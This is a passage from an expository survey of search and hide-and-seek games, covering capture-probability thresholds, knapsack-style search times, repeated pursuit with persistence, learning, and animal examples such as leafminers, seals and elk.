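The composite game paper cites Washburn's work on search in a fixed region and Thomas and Washburn's on dynamic search games, but not Norris. The 2008 paper cites the same two works, along with research on ambushes and on targets that avoid the searcher. MaRDI, a database of mathematical publications, links Owen and McCormick's paper to later work on foraging predators and on search games over graphs. In 2022, McCormick and Owen published another hide-and-seek game in *The Role of Deception in a Game of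 'Hide and Seek'*.

A manhunt can also start from what the searcher knows about the fugitive's friends and relatives. American forces captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit in December 2003 after mapping his network of trusted relatives and clan members and capturing some of them in raids. Owen and McCormick's game begins after detective work has produced a list of the hider's feasible locations.

### Old leads and several search teams

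A tip-off does not always lead to a capture, because the hider may leave before the searcher arrives. The survival matrix shows roughly how quickly a tip-off loses its value. In the first example above, suppose someone sees the hider at location 1 and he then remains free. The probability that he is at location 1 is 0.667 after one round and 0.508 after four, by which time the sighting is almost useless to the searcher. A tip-off would stay useful for longer if he moved less often.

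This calculation keeps both players' strategies fixed. In a real manhunt, the searcher would rush to where someone had seen the hider, and a hider who knew about the sighting would expect her to. Hohzaki describes a separate family of models, called datum search games, that start with a sighting. The target chooses his speed and course across an open plane, and the searcher decides how to distribute her resources as the area where he could be grows. Hohzaki and Alan Washburn found approximate equilibria for these games. When human operators later played a simulated version, their results agreed well with the theory.

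Owen and McCormick's model also has only one searcher. With several, their positions relative to each other matter, because two searchers in the same place cover less ground than two in different places. *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* (2021) studies a small case with two searchers and one hider on a triangle. In each period everyone either stays put or moves, and the hider loses as soon as either searcher finds him. While he is still free, the searchers are either together or apart, so a two-by-two matrix of transition probabilities between these two states is enough to calculate the expected capture time.

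Each side chooses only its probability of staying put, and all the searchers must use the same probability. At the equilibrium, the hider stays put with probability about 0.51 and each searcher with probability about 0.28, so the searchers move more often. It was not obvious that an equilibrium would exist, because the minimax theorem doesn't cover players who must use the same probability in every period.

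These searchers are a team and don't care which of them finds the hider, but police forces or bounty hunters might care a great deal. Duvocelle, Flesch and colleagues (2022), in *A competitive search game*, note that almost all games with several searchers assume cooperation. They study rival searchers instead, with a target that moves according to a Markov process and doesn't respond to them. Hohzaki has studied a game in which the target tries to avoid two selfish searchers, whose rewards depend on whether one of them finds him alone or both find him at once. This game is not zero-sum, so the minimax argument that identifies the worst-case prior with the hider's best strategy doesn't apply.

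## How did Gal and Casas join hiding to escape?

A fugitive in Owen and McCormick's manhunt can lose the game while moving between hideouts. In other games he is also in danger when the searcher finds him, but he can still try to escape. *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations* (Gal and Casas, 2014) combines the search and the pursuit in a single game. Researchers had usually studied the two stages separately and with different mathematics. Most pursuit games have solutions in pure strategies, whereas most search games require mixed ones. Gal and Casas had immune systems, predators and counterterrorism in mind.

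### The rules

The hider picks one of n locations and stays there. The searcher picks k different locations and looks once in each. If she looks where he is hiding, she always finds him, but he then tries to escape, and she catches him with probability c_i, the capture probability of location i. Both players know these probabilities. The hider wins if he escapes or if she never looks in his location. In later versions, a hider who escapes may have to hide again. The payoff is the probability of capture, which the searcher wants to maximise.

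The model represents the chase at each location with a single number. It also leaves out search time, so the order in which the searcher checks locations doesn't matter, and a pure strategy for the searcher is just a set of k locations.

### The threshold

Number the locations so that c₁ is the smallest capture probability, which makes location 1 the best place to escape from. Let

λ = 1 / (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/c_n).

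The value of the game is the smaller of kλ and c₁. The optimal strategies depend on whether k is below the threshold c₁/λ:

| | Hider | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| k below c₁/λ | chooses location i with probability λ/c_i | looks at location i with probability kλ/c_i |
| k at or above c₁/λ | always chooses location 1 | always looks at location 1, and at every other location i with probability at least c₁/c_i |

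The proof takes each player in turn. Suppose the hider chooses location i with probability λ/c_i. For every location i, a searcher who looks there then catches him with probability (λ/c_i) × c_i = λ. He can be in only one place, so if she looks in k different locations, she catches him with probability kλ. If he always chooses location 1 instead, she catches him with probability at most c₁. He can choose the better of these strategies, so he can hold her to the smaller of kλ and c₁.

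Below the threshold, the searcher's probabilities kλ/c_i add up to k, and none exceeds 1. Wherever the hider is, she finds and catches him with probability (kλ/c_i) × c_i = kλ. At or above the threshold, the values c₁/c_i add up to c₁/λ, which is no more than k, so she has enough looks to search each location i with probability at least c₁/c_i. She then catches him with probability at least c₁ wherever he is.

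Two restatements of this theorem contain misprints. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) defines λ as the sum of the 1/c_i, when it should be the reciprocal of that sum. *Prey Should Hide More Randomly When Predator Attacks More Persistently* (Gal, Alpern and Casas, 2015) defines λ correctly, but above the threshold it has the searcher look at location i with probability at least kλ/c_i, which is more than 1 for location 1. A more general theorem in the same paper gives the correct figure, c₁/c_i.

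If three locations have capture probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2.5. They sum to 17.5, so λ = 1/17.5, or about 0.057, and the threshold is 1.75.

| Looks | Value | Hider's probabilities | Searcher's looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | one location, with the same probabilities as the hider |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | location 1, plus location 2 with probability between 0.5 and 0.75, otherwise location 3 |
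| 3 | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | all three |

With one look, this is the same game that Norris's players repeat when moves are free, except that capture probabilities replace detection probabilities. With two looks, the searcher would have to look at location 1 with probability 2 × 0.571, or 1.14, to make all three locations equally dangerous. A probability can't exceed 1, so location 1 is safer than the others even if she always looks there, and the hider stays there.

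The threshold can also be read as a weighted count of the locations, in which location i counts for c₁/c_i. In the example, the three locations count for 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so together they are worth 1.75 locations as good as the best one. Once the searcher has at least that many looks, the hider gains nothing from using the weaker ones. For n identical locations, the threshold is n. Gal and colleagues give an example of nine locations with capture probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, where the threshold is only 2.83, so three looks are enough to make the hider use only the best location.

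When k equals the threshold, kλ equals c₁ and both hiding strategies do equally well. Location 1 is the only optimal choice only when k is above the threshold and no other location has an equally low capture probability, so the claim in the restatements that it is the only optimal choice from the threshold onwards is too strong.

### Hard to find or hard to catch

The hider has to choose between making himself hard to find and making himself hard to catch. In the same example, these are his chances of capture if the searcher knows how he chooses his location and responds as well as she can:

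| How he hides | One look | Two looks | Three looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each location with probability 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.233 |
| Location i with probability λ/c_i | 0.057 | 0.114 | 0.171 |
| Always at location 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the hider chooses evenly, a single look finds him one time in three, but the searcher looks at location 3, where he is easiest to catch. If he always uses location 1, she finds him every time and catches him one time in ten. The equalizing prior is a compromise in which he spends more than half his time at location 1, where his chance of escape is best, and the rest elsewhere, so that she can't be sure of finding him.

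More looks make it harder for the hider to avoid being found, but they don't change his chance of escaping from location 1. When the number of looks is above the threshold, he therefore relies on escaping and gains nothing by keeping his location secret.

The theorem assumes that both players know k. A hider who doesn't know it may prepare for too many looks or too few. If he prepares for two looks and the searcher has one, his chance of capture is 0.1 when it could have been 0.057. If he prepares for one and she has two, it is 0.114 when it could have been 0.1. This gap grows if he prepares for one look and she has more than two, and with three looks his chance of capture is 0.071 higher than it could have been.

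Each look below the threshold adds λ to the searcher's probability of capturing the hider, and looks beyond it add nothing. With two or more looks, she can improve her chances only by getting better at catching him at location 1. Suppose she has two looks and raises c₁ from 0.1 to 0.15. The threshold rises to 2.125, so the hider starts to randomise again, with probabilities 0.471, 0.353 and 0.176. This keeps the value at 0.141, slightly below the 0.15 she would get if he always hid at location 1.

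### Capture probabilities and detection probabilities

Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, use the same kind of number for the chance that an inspection finds what is hidden. The change of meaning doesn't affect the mathematics of this game, because the searcher visits each location at most once and the result is the same whether she overlooks the hider or finds him and he escapes.

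The pure strategy of always hiding at location 1 depends on the rule that the searcher has only one chance at each location. In Gal and Casas's model, a failed pursuit ends the game. Suppose instead that 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are detection probabilities and that she can use both of her looks in the same place. Two looks at location 1 would find a hider there with probability 0.19, so always hiding there is no longer optimal. His optimal probabilities of hiding at the three locations become 0.597, 0.269 and 0.134, and the value of the game is 0.113. She uses both looks at location 1 about 15 per cent of the time.

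### Choosing which locations to search together

The searcher's strategy specifies how likely she is to look at each location. To carry it out, she has to draw a random set of k different locations that includes each location with the right probability. She can't draw k times from the same distribution, because she might draw the same location twice.

Suppose there are four locations with capture probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the searcher has two looks. Here λ is 6/77 and the threshold is about 2.57, so she should look at the four locations with probabilities 60/77, 40/77, 30/77 and 24/77 respectively, which add up to 2. To choose two locations with these probabilities, she can lay four segments of these lengths end to end, pick a random point in the first unit of the line, and mark a second point exactly one unit further along. She looks at the two locations whose segments contain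 the points. No segment is longer than one unit, so the points always fall in different segments.

| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 23/77 |
| 1 and 3 | 30/77 |
| 1 and 4 | 7/77 |
| 2 and 4 | 17/77 |

Location 1 appears in three pairs, whose probabilities total 60/77, and the totals for the other locations are also correct. The capture probability is 12/77, or about 0.156, wherever the hider is. The searcher never looks at locations 2 and 3 together, or at 3 and 4, but the hider can't exploit this because he makes only one choice.

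Bahamondes and Dahan solve this problem for a larger game, where the hider conceals several items and each location has room for a limited number. Their example is a police department that inspects warehouses for drugs or weapons, perhaps with dogs that work better in some buildings than in others. The searcher tries to minimize the expected number of undetected items. Both players choose among a vast number of combinations, but Bahamondes and Dahan prove that only the inspection probability and the expected number of items at each location matter, and they find formulas for both. Their algorithm then turns these values into random choices among combinations. Its running time grows with the square of the number of locations, while the number of combinations it uses grows only in proportion to the number of locations.

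Limiting how many items fit at each location can change where the searcher should look. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, suppose the searcher has two looks and the hider has two items. If both items fit at location 1, he puts them there, and she always looks there and finds 0.2 items on average. If each location has room for only one, he still puts one at location 1, and he puts the other at location 2 with probability 3/4 and at location 3 with probability 1/4. She then always looks at location 2, tosses a coin to choose between the other two, and finds 0.25 items on average. She looks at location 1 only half the time, even though it certainly contains an item, because he can't put a second one there and so she has less need to deter him from using it.

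### When locations take different times to search

In Alpern and Lee's model, searching location i takes t_i units of time and the searcher has k units in total. She can search any set of locations whose times add up to at most k. If she knows the prior, each location is worth h_i c_i, the probability that she finds and catches the hider there, and she wants the set with the highest total value. This is the knapsack problem, in which a traveller with a bag of limited capacity must choose which objects to pack.

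The Blackwell–Black rule, which tells the searcher to look wherever she gains most per unit of time, can fail here. Alpern and Lee give an example with four locations and seven units of search time:

| Location | Search time | Capture probability | Hider's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 12/23 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.15 | 8/23 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.4 | 3/23 |

Suppose first that each location has probability 1/4. Under the rule, she searches location 2 and then location 3, the only other location that fits into the remaining four units. Together they give her a capture probability of 0.0875. Location 4 has a lower capture probability per unit of time, but searching it uses all seven units and gives her 0.1.

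The searcher has three sensible choices in this game: location 1 alone, location 4 alone, or locations 2 and 3 together. She uses them with probabilities 12/23, 3/23 and 8/23, and the value is 6/115, or about 0.052. The hider never uses location 2, because whenever she has time to search location 3 she also has time to search location 2, where he is easier to catch. In the original game, the equalizing prior gives every location some probability, and the hider abandons the weaker ones only when there are too many looks. Here he avoids a location because of which locations she has time to search together.

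Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, had already posed the same game, with search costs instead of search times. They show that because computers can quickly find nearly optimal solutions to the knapsack problem, even when an exact solution would take too long, nearly optimal strategies for the whole game can also be found quickly. An algorithm can find strategies within any chosen error of optimal, and its running time grows only polynomially as the number of locations rises or the permitted error shrinks.

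### The irregular case

Alpern and Lee instead look for families of games with exact solutions. In one family, the number of locations n is odd and the total search time k equals n. Location i takes i units of time to search, and the capture probabilities fall as i rises, so higher-numbered locations are better for the hider in both respects. He uses only those above n/2, because any two of them take more than n units to search, so the searcher can search at most one. He chooses among these with probability proportional to 1/c_i, as in the original game. She pairs each of them with the location that exactly uses up her remaining time.

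With five locations and capture probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the worst-case prior changes as follows when she has more time:

| Search time | Prior at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/11 | 3/11 | 6/11 | 0.0545 |
| 7 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.0667 |
| 9 | 0 | 3/37 | 4/37 | 6/37 | 24/37 | 0.0973 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

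(Alpern and Lee print the value for nine units as 18/185, which is correct, but give its decimal form as 0.0943.)

As the searcher gets more time, the hider usually uses fewer and better locations, which agrees with the original theorem. The exception is at nine units of time, when he uses location 2, which he avoids when the searcher has less time or more.

With eight units the searcher can't search both location 4 and location 5, so the hider only has to divide his time between those two. With nine she can, so dividing his time that way no longer protects him. But after searching location 5 she has four units left, enough for location 4, for locations 1 and 3, or for locations 1 and 2. She can't cover all of these alternatives, so he occasionally hides at 2, 3 or 4. She searches 4 and 5 with probability 17/37; 1, 3 and 5 with probability 11/37; 1, 2 and 5 with probability 8/37; and 2, 3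 and 4 with probability 1/37. She therefore skips location 5 only one time in 37. Randomising in this way lowers his chance of capture only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.0973.

With ten units of time, she has five left after searching location 5. She can toss a coin to decide whether to search locations 1 and 4 or locations 2 and 3. A hider at any of those four locations then faces a capture probability of at least 0.1, so he has no reason to leave location 5. Alpern and Lee prove the general result that the hider should stay at the last location if the searcher, in the time left after searching it, could make the capture probability at least as high everywhere else.

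They only conjecture that there is always a search time above which he stays there, but this follows from a simple argument. Extra time can't hurt the searcher, so the value never falls as k rises. The value also can't exceed the lowest capture probability, and it reaches that level at the latest when she has time to search everywhere. In the original game, the hider used the same prior for every k below the threshold, but that pattern doesn't carry over.

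### Two types of location

The regularity returns when there are many locations of only two types. Alpern and Lee imagine a fugitive in an apartment complex, where small rooms are quick to search and hard to escape from, while parking lots take longer to search and are easier to escape from. Suppose there are ten rooms, each with a search time of 1 and a capture probability of 0.5, and three parking lots, each with a search time of 2 and a capture probability of 0.2. The searcher has four units of time.

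The hider chooses each location with probability proportional to t_i/c_i, which puts him in a room with probability 0.4 and in a parking lot with probability 0.6. The searcher should search 1.2 parking lots on average, for example by searching one with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2, and spend the rest of her time on rooms. The value is k divided by the sum of all the t_i/c_i, which is 0.08 here. That sum has the same form as the expected search time when the hider can move freely, but with capture probabilities in place of detection probabilities.

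The formula works only if the searcher has enough locations of each type to fill her time and can search the required average number of large ones. With only one unit of time, for instance, she could not search a parking lot, so the hider would be completely safe in one. Alpern and Lee conjecture that the formula holds up to some critical search time, after which the hider always uses the type with the lower capture probability. Their own smallest example, which has one location of each type and search times of 1 and 3, contradicts this. With three units of time, the searcher can search either location but not both, so the hider ignores the search times and chooses in proportion to 1/c_i.

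### Wasps, seals and elk

Casas works on insects, and the animal that fits the model best is a leafminer, a caterpillar that lives inside a leaf. As it feeds, it leaves pale windows, sometimes more than a hundred, where only the leaf's outer skin remains. A parasitic wasp that lands on the leaf to lay an egg in the caterpillar has to strike through a window, because the rest of the mine is too tough to pierce. Gal and colleagues treat each window as a location. A look begins when the wasp explores a window with its antennae, and the pursuit begins when it stabs through the window with its ovipositor. They ignore the fact that a large caterpillar can lie under several windows at once, and that a wasp occasionally overlooks a caterpillar that is there.

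In this case, the observations show that the caterpillar flees to fully random places. The theory predicts this if all the windows are equally dangerous, but the observations provide little evidence about the threshold. With a hundred identical windows, the threshold is a hundred looks, and the caterpillar would choose evenly among the windows if the wasp had any smaller number of looks. Testing the theorem would require places with different capture probabilities and an estimate of how many the predator inspects before it gives up. Gal and colleagues searched extensively for a study that mapped the hiding places precisely enough to test their predictions, and found none.

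They also considered ringed seals, which polar bears and Inuit hunters ambush at their breathing holes. The seals have many holes in summer but fewer in winter, when they have to keep each one open through ice that can be more than two metres thick. One survey suggests there are about two or three holes per square kilometre. Gal and colleagues did not model this case because there are few records of how quickly bears or hunters switch between holes.

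Elk may prefer to be hard to catch. They seem to favour areas full of fallen trees, where the logs make pursuit difficult, according to a book on wolves by Mech, Smith and MacNulty (2015) that Alpern and Lee cite. This fits a hider who always uses the location with the lowest capture probability, but it also fits one below the threshold, who uses that location most often but not always. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know how often the elk hide somewhere else and how many places the wolves search.

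## What happens when a hider who escapes can hide again?

In Gal and Casas's game, a hider who escapes the pursuit has won. A real searcher may come after him again, so Gal and colleagues extend the game to multiple rounds. Each round follows the original rules and gives the searcher k looks. If she finds the hider and he escapes, she gives up with probability 1 − β, and he wins. With probability β she persists, and he chooses a location again, which can be the one he just escaped from. The payoff is the probability that she eventually catches him.

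The persistence β is a fixed number that both players know. In nature it depends partly on the terrain. Gal and colleagues cite Morice and others (2013), who found that leaf litter cut the likelihood of a second pursuit to nearly zero, compared with a flat surface.

Even when β = 1, the searcher continues only after a failed pursuit. If she doesn't find the hider in a round, the game ends, and much of what follows depends on this rule.

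### What finding the hider is worth

Let V be the value of the game. If the searcher finds the hider at location i, she catches him with probability c_i. With probability (1 − c_i)β he escapes and she persists, and they are then back at the start of a game worth V to her. Finding him at location i is therefore worth

w_i = c_i + (1 − c_i)βV.

Each round is the single-round game with w_i in place of c_i. When the hider randomises, he chooses location i with probability V/(k·w_i), the searcher looks there with probability V/w_i, and her probabilities have to add up to k:

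V/w₁ + V/w₂ + … + V/w_n = k.

V also appears inside each w_i, but the left side always rises with V, so the equation has only one positive solution.

Suppose there are two locations with capture probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and one look per round. If β = 0, the value is 1/(10 + 2.5) = 0.08 and the hider is at location 1 with probability 0.8. If β = 1, the value is 1/6. Substituting V = 1/6 into the formula for w_i gives w₁ = 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. The two terms of the sum are then 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1 as required.

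| Persistence β | Worth of finding him at 1 | Worth of finding him at 2 | Hider's probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.433 | 0.743, 0.257 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.167 |

Both players use the same probabilities in every round. After an escape, the locations, number of looks, capture probabilities and persistence are the same as at the start, and the game has no time limit. The players therefore face the same problem again, and the same solution works. A strategy that depends only on the current situation, not on the round number or earlier play, is called stationary.

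It isn't obvious that a hider could gain nothing by varying his choices from round to round. Gal and colleagues rule this out by fixing the searcher's probabilities, which leaves the hider with a one-player decision problem. In problems of this type, always making the same choice does as well as any more elaborate plan, so they only have to check the hider who goes to one location every time. With β = 1 in the example, a hider who always goes to location 1 meets the searcher there with probability 2/3 in each round. She eventually catches him with probability

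(2/3 × 0.1) / (1 − 2/3 × 0.9) = 1/6.

A hider who always goes to location 2 gets (1/3 × 0.4) / (1 − 1/3 × 0.6), which is also 1/6. The same method shows that the searcher can't beat the hider's fixed probabilities.

### Why persistence makes hiding more random

Location 1 is attractive to the hider because he usually escapes from it. If the searcher never persists, an escape wins him the game, and being found at location 2 is four times as bad for him as being found at location 1. If she always persists, an escape only gets him another round, and being found at location 2 is only twice as bad. He then wins only when she looks in the wrong place, so he has more reason to be unpredictable.

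If the hider ignored this and kept hiding at locations 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a searcher with β = 1 could catch him with probability 0.286 by always looking at location 1. He could have limited her to 0.167. If he always hid at location 1, she would eventually catch him by looking there every time.

With more looks per round, there is again a threshold above which the hider always uses the location with the lowest capture probability. If c₁ is that probability, the threshold is

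M = the sum over all locations of c₁ / (c_i(1 − β) + c₁β).

With β = 0 this is the threshold of the single-round game. It rises with β and reaches n, the number of locations, at β = 1. Gal (2015), in *Repeated hide-seek and pursuit-evasion games*, stresses the consequence: when the searcher always persists, it is optimal to make all locations equally attractive to her, however many looks she has. (If she has n looks, she finds the hider in every round and eventually catches him wherever he goes.)

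Gal and colleagues give an example with capture probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With one or two looks the hider randomises at any level of persistence. With three looks he randomises only if β is above about 0.469:

| Persistence β | Hider's probabilities, three looks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.294 |
| 0.8 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.506 |

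The hider is always at location 1 just below 0.469, but only about one time in three just above it.

Extra looks in the same round make the hider rely more on escaping, but if the searcher persists for extra rounds, each escape is worth less, so the hider relies more on secrecy.

The evidence from animals is indirect. Domenici and others, cited by Gal and colleagues, report that cockroaches flee at more variable angles when attacks are more persistent, but this concerns the direction of flight rather than the choice of hiding place. Lizards and grasshoppers also change tactics after repeated approaches, but the model leaves out that a lizard gets cold in a rock crevice and a grasshopper hiding low on a grass stem can't feed. The predators in those experiments were humans, who let the animals get away.

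### A hideout that works only once

A seal that has just escaped a bear may prefer not to surface at the same hole, so Gal and colleagues also study a version in which the hider can't return to the location he has just escaped from. The game has the same four locations, with one look per round and at most two rounds, and the searcher always persists after the first round.

| | Hider's first-round probabilities | Value |
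|---|---|---|
| He may return | 0.355, 0.263, 0.209, 0.173 | 0.093 |
| He may not return | 0.331, 0.268, 0.218, 0.183 | 0.100 |

Using location 1, the best location, in the first round now has a further drawback, because the hider can't use it again after an escape. The hider therefore saves it for later slightly more often.

### Capture on the way to the next hideout

In all these versions an escaped hider reaches his next location safely. *A stochastic game model of searching predators and hiding prey* (2019), by Alpern, Gal, Lee and Casas, drops that assumption, and Lee's *Three Essays on Sequential Learning in Search Pursuit Games and Jury Voting* (2021) works through the same model. After escaping at location i, the hider chooses a location j, possibly i again. The searcher catches him on the way with probability ρ_ij, which depends on the ground between the two places. If he arrives,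 she makes her k looks. He wins if she doesn't look at j. If she does, she catches him with probability c_j, and otherwise he escapes and chooses again.

Unlike Norris's hider, this hider moves only after the searcher has found him, because he wins the game as soon as a search fails.

The model is a stochastic game, in which play moves between states. In each state both players choose at the same time, and their choices determine the immediate payoff and the probability of each possible next state. The state here is the location the hider last escaped from, because the dangers of his next journey depend on it. A stationary strategy can use different probabilities in different states, but must use the same probabilities each time play returns to a given state.

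Lloyd Shapley proved that such a game has a value in every state, and that both players have optimal stationary strategies, if each round has some chance of ending the game whatever they do. This condition holds here because the game ends when the searcher misses the hider or catches him, and if she finds him, she catches him with probability at least c₁. Shapley's proof also gives a way to calculate the values. One guesses the value of each state, solves a single round as if the guesses were correct, replaces the guesses with the results, and repeats. Each repetition multiplies the error by at most about 1 − c₁.

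In Lee's example, the capture probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and the searcher gets one look per round. Staying put is safe, the searcher always persists, and moving between the two locations carries either no risk or a 30 per cent risk of capture.

| | Safe moves | 30% risk per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture if he chooses by coin toss | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Chance of capture if he plays optimally | 0.22 | 0.30 |
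| Chance that he leaves location 1 after escaping there | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Chance that he leaves location 2 after escaping there | 0.74 | 0.74 |

(Lee rounds more coarsely, and prints 0.29 for the optimal value with risk and 0.40 for the chance of leaving location 1.)

The third row looks wrong at first, because the hider leaves the better location more often when leaving is dangerous. Two identical locations show why this happens. To keep the searcher indifferent, the hider must be equally likely to be at either location when she looks. Let s be the probability that he stays. If each move ends in capture with probability ρ, he reaches the other location with probability (1 − s)(1 − ρ). Setting this equal to s gives

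s = (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ),

which falls as ρ rises. Some of his journeys end in capture, so he has to set out more often to make the other location a credible place to look. Suppose that both capture probabilities are 0.2 and the searcher always persists:

| Risk per move | He sets out | He arrives | She eventually catches him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.310 |
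| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.808 |

He sets out more often but arrives less often, and the risk does him a lot of harm.

If the searcher never gives up, the hider should sometimes move at any risk short of certain capture, because she would eventually catch him if he always stayed put. If she may give up, he should stay put when the risk of moving is high enough. With β = 0.5, a hider who never moves is caught with total probability 0.2/(1 − 0.5 + 0.1), or 1/3, so he shouldn't make any journey riskier than that.

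In all of these games, the payoff is the same whether the searcher catches the hider in the first round or the tenth. Lee at one point describes the results of the example as differences in capture time, but they are probabilities of eventual capture. In the earlier game with capture probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 and β = 1, optimal play lasts 1.9 rounds on average, and slightly more than half of the captures happen in the first round. Lee suggests giving the searcher a small penalty for each look, so that she prefers an early capture. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, since the hider cares far more about surviving than about the searcher's effort.

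### A limit on the total number of looks

Unlike a predator with limited energy, a searcher with persistence β gets a new set of k looks after each escape. In a 2015 talk, Gal mentioned a version in which every look reduces the number left, even if the hider escapes, and a computational scheme for solving it. Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues conclude in *Counterintuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budgets* that differences in protection between hiding places matter more than the number of places.

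A small invented game shows how this can happen. The searcher has five looks in total and checks one location at a time until she finds the hider. If he escapes, he hides again and she continues with her remaining looks. He wins if she runs out. The state is now the number of looks remaining.

| Capture probabilities | Chance of capture with five looks |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.596 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.476 |
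| 0.1, 0.4 | 0.396 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.388 |
| 0.05, 0.4 | 0.222 |

A third identical location helps the hider considerably, but he does better still with two unequal locations whose capture probabilities also average 0.25. Once he has one good location, adding a poor one barely helps him, while halving the good location's capture probability nearly halves his chance of capture.

When the capture probabilities are 0.1 at location 1 and 0.4 at location 2, the hider stays at location 1 until the searcher has one look left. He then chooses location 1 with probability 0.8 and location 2 with probability 0.2, as in the single-round game. While she has two or more looks left, she can check both places and will find him. Hiding at location 2 could make her waste at most one look, but he would be four times as likely to be caught when she found him. In the game with β = 1 and one look per round,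 he randomises every time because a single wrong look ends the search.

### Learning which hideouts are good

So far both players have known every capture probability. Alpern and Lee study a game in which the players have to learn these probabilities. There are two locations, and each independently has a capture probability of 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chances. The searcher looks in one location per round. If she finds the hider in the first round and he escapes, they play a second and final round.

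An escape is evidence that the location is a good one for the hider. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its capture probability is the lower one rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The believed capture probability falls from 1/2 to

2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9,

while for the other location it remains 1/2. In the second round both players therefore return to the scene of the escape with probability 9/17, or about 53 per cent. The hider goes back because it now looks safer, and the searcher goes back because he does.

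In the first round, learning changes nothing about how they play. The two locations look exactly alike, so both players choose evenly, as they would if they knew that both capture probabilities were 1/2. The effect shows up in the value. The second round is worth 4/17 to the searcher, so the whole game is worth

1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 4/17) = 21/68,

or about 0.309. With both capture probabilities known to be 1/2, it would be worth 5/16, or about 0.313. The hider gains slightly from the uncertainty because there is a second round only if he has escaped, and in that case one of the locations is probably better than average for him.

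First-round play can change if the players know more about one location than the other. Suppose that location 1 is known to have a capture probability of 1/2, while location 2 has 1/3 or 2/3 as before. In a single round, both players would choose each location with equal probability, but with two rounds they choose location 2 slightly more often, about 50.3 per cent of the time. The hider learns something useful only from an escape at location 2.

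Lee extends the game to more rounds. If a third round is possible, the players return to the scene of a first-round escape with probability 99/191, about 52 per cent, instead of 53 per cent. As with persistence, this is because an escape in the second round no longer wins the game, so the hider gains less from using the safer location. Lee also proves that, in the two-round game with identical prospects, learning favours the hider whatever the two possible capture probabilities are. A hurricane or drought that forces predator and prey to relearn the terrain should therefore help the prey, though in the worked example the advantage is only about one per cent of the game's value.

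## How much depends on what the players see and where the hider can go?

Norris's moonshiner has spies and can move between any two locations in a single night. Other models remove one or both of these advantages, and some also let the searcher see or do more.

### A hider without spies

The results for Norris's two extreme games hold whether or not the hider sees where the searcher looks, because a hider who can't move has no use for that information and one who moves freely can get the full value without it.

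In between, when each move has a cost μ, spies reduce the hider's moving costs. Take two identical locations with detection probability 1/2. A hider with spies moves only to the location the searcher has just checked. He averages half a move before he is found, so he can guarantee 4 − μ/2. Without spies, he can restore the even prior only by moving with probability 1/2 after every failed look, wherever he is. There are three failed looks on average, so he makes 1.5 moves on average and gets 4 − 3μ/2. Staying put gives him 3.5, which is better once a move costs more than 1/3. With spies, moving is better than staying put until the cost reaches 1. There may be better ways to move without spies, but none can guarantee him more than 4 − μ/2, since a hider with spies could ignore them.

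The same hider doesn't need spies if the searcher never misses him when she looks in his location. With only two locations, if she looks and doesn't find him, he knows she has just looked in the other one.

Seeing where the searcher looks helps the hider most when she never looks in the same place twice. Efron (1963) showed in *Optimum Evasion Versus Systematic Search* that the hider's best strategy against such a search is never to return to a place where he has hidden before. If he can't see her looks, this makes sense because she wasn't searching his old hiding place while he was in it, so she is more likely to search it later than a place he hasn't used. Suppose that she searches four locations in random order and her looks never miss. If he uses a new location for each look, he survives the whole search with probability 9/24. If he returns to his first location for the last look, the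 probability is 8/24. A hider who sees the looks can move into the first place she searches after she has searched it and stay there, so he survives with probability 18/24.

### Moving only to the next location

Suppose now that the hider can move only to a neighbouring location between looks, while the searcher can still look anywhere. If moves are free and the hider sees each look, he does as well as he would if he could move anywhere.

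With three locations in a row and looks that never miss, the value is three looks if the hider can move anywhere between looks. To guarantee it, he has to be equally likely to be in each location before every look. After a failed look at location 1, he is at 2 or 3 with probability 1/2 each. If he can move only to an adjacent location, he can't go straight from 3 to 1, but he can make all three probabilities 1/3 again by moving from 2 to 1 with probability 2/3 and from 3 to 2 with probability 1/3.

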